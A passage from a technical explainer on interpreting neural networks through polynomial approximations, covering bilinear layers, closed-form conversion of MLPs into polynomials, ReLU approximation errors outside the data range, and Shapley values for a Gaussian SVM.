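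A harder test came from a public challenge to work out the rule a network had been trained to follow when labeling digits. The rule labeled an image "true" if it was similar to one particular 1, or to that 1 with light and dark reversed. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target image. A squared response suits this rule unusually well because it treats an image and its negative alike. They note that their method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

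*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, explains why one might accept a change of architecture. The usual tools for finding features in a network analyse its activations on some dataset, which leaves doubts about how the features behave on other data. Reading the weights of a bilinear layer requires no dataset.

Using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. In language models, they did as well as the common alternatives for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. However, the exact quadratic form covers only one layer. Two stacked bilinear layers give a polynomial of degree 4 and three give degree 8, so the number of terms for a deep network grows as quickly as it does for a high-degree kernel.

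### Approximating ordinary layers

Instead of retraining a network that already has ordinary layers, one can find the polynomial closest to each layer. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) gives formulas that compute these polynomials directly. The accompanying software handles ordinary layers and gated layers, which resemble bilinear layers but pass one of the two sums through a nonlinear function.

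A single ReLU unit with one input shows how a direct formula is possible. Suppose the input x follows a standard normal distribution, and look for the quadratic with the smallest average squared error. The calculation needs only the averages of ReLU(x), x·ReLU(x) and x²·ReLU(x), which are known integrals equal to 0.399, 0.5 and 0.798. The best quadratic is

0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x²

and it explains 96.7% of the variance in the unit's output. With several normally distributed inputs, each unit's weighted sum is also normal, so the same integrals apply and one can add up the results over all units. In a deeper network, the later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, which are usually not normal.

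The coefficients depend on the assumed input distribution. For the unit ReLU(x1 + x2) with independent standard normal inputs, the best quadratic has a coefficient of 0.28 on x1·x2. Doubling the inputs' standard deviation reduces this coefficient to 0.14, although the network is the same. The unit has no interaction at any input where x1 + x2 is positive, because its output is x1 + x2. The polynomial's interaction term comes from the ReLU's bend at zero, averaged over the input distribution.

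### Outside the data range

Raising the degree to 4 improves the approximation of the single ReLU unit. The best polynomial is then

0.150 + 0.5x + 0.299x² − 0.017x⁴

and it explains 98.6% of the variance. The table compares both polynomials with the unit.

| x | ReLU | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 15.1 | −141.2 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
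| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 25.1 | −131.2 |

About 99.7% of standard normal inputs lie between −3 and 3. The degree-4 polynomial is clearly better in that range, but at an input of 10 it is wrong by 141 and has the wrong sign. Raising the degree can't fix this, because any polynomial of degree 2 or more eventually grows faster than a ReLU unit. The score of a Gaussian SVM approaches its constant b far from the training data, so every polynomial that isn't constant eventually diverges from it too.

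The coefficient of x² also rose by half, from 0.199 to 0.299, when the x⁴ term entered. Both polynomials are good approximations of the same unit, so neither number is "the" contribution of x². (In the orthogonal basis that matches the normal distribution, the earlier coefficients would have stayed the same.)

The error on a single case can differ greatly from the average. For the quadratic, the typical error is about 0.11, but the error at 3 is 0.49. Guaranteeing the right class for every case requires a bound on the largest error over the relevant inputs, as it does when the list of terms is shortened.

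Computing an explanation can also require evaluating the model outside the data range, even when every case is inside it. Shapley values with a baseline use the model's scores at points that combine feature values from the explained case and the baseline. For example, the Gaussian SVM with γ = 1 for the two training points (2,1) and (1,−1) can be approximated by 0.4x1 + 0.8x2 − 0.6, which has no error at either point. Explaining (2,1) with (1,−1) as the baseline also requires the scores at (2,−1) and (1,1). The linear function gives −0.6 and 0.6 there, while the SVM gives −0.35 and 0.35. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore 0.4 for the approximation and 0.65 for the SVM.
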